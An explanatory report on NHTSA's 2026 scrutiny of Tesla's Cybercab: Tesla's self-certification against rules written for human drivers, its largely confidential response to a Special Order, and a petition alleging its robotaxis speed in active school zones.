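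Lambert expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers were never meant for cars that drive themselves. The argument has some merit, since a passenger who is not supposed to drive has no use for a brake pedal. But Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that NHTSA had begun work on eight new rules in the past year, including one on brake pedals and one on rearview mirrors, and that the existing standards remain in force until it finishes. This suggests that NHTSA thinks those standards still apply to cars like the Cybercab, even if it no longer thinks they are sensible.

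Zoox took a safer legal route than Tesla. It petitioned NHTSA for permission and got it in July, according to Stan's *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (2026). Tesla's choice to self-certify therefore looks more like a gamble on timing than a dispute over whether such cars should be allowed. Tesla and the Trump administration both want to remove regulatory barriers to automated cars but may disagree about how quickly, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026).

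Tesla had until 30 September to answer the Special Order. It asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it 30 days. The public version of Tesla's response is one sentence, in which the company declares the entire file confidential business information. Tesla may well have given NHTSA a full answer, but nobody outside the company and the agency can judge its argument.

NHTSA had announced no finding of a violation by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026), and apparently none by early December. The agency had estimated that the audit covered 1,000 Cybercabs, but by 4 December Tesla had 1,224 registered in Texas alone and hoped to deliver the first ones to customers by the end of the year.

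### The school-zone petition

The school-zone inquiry is at an earlier stage. On 23 September someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate whether Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones, and on 9 October the agency opened a file to evaluate the request. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) covers the Model Y and the Cybercab when the automated system is driving.

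The evidence so far is limited. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and NHTSA's summary lists four reports, with no crashes, injuries or deaths. The videos can show that the cars sometimes speed in school zones, but not how often. The allegation is still worth checking because a fault in how the software handles school-zone limits could affect every car in the fleet and put children at risk.

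NHTSA was deciding whether to grant the petition and open a defect investigation, so news reports that it was "investigating" the cars over school zones were a little premature. The agency does not appear to have announced a decision by early December, and Tesla does not appear to have responded publicly to the allegation.
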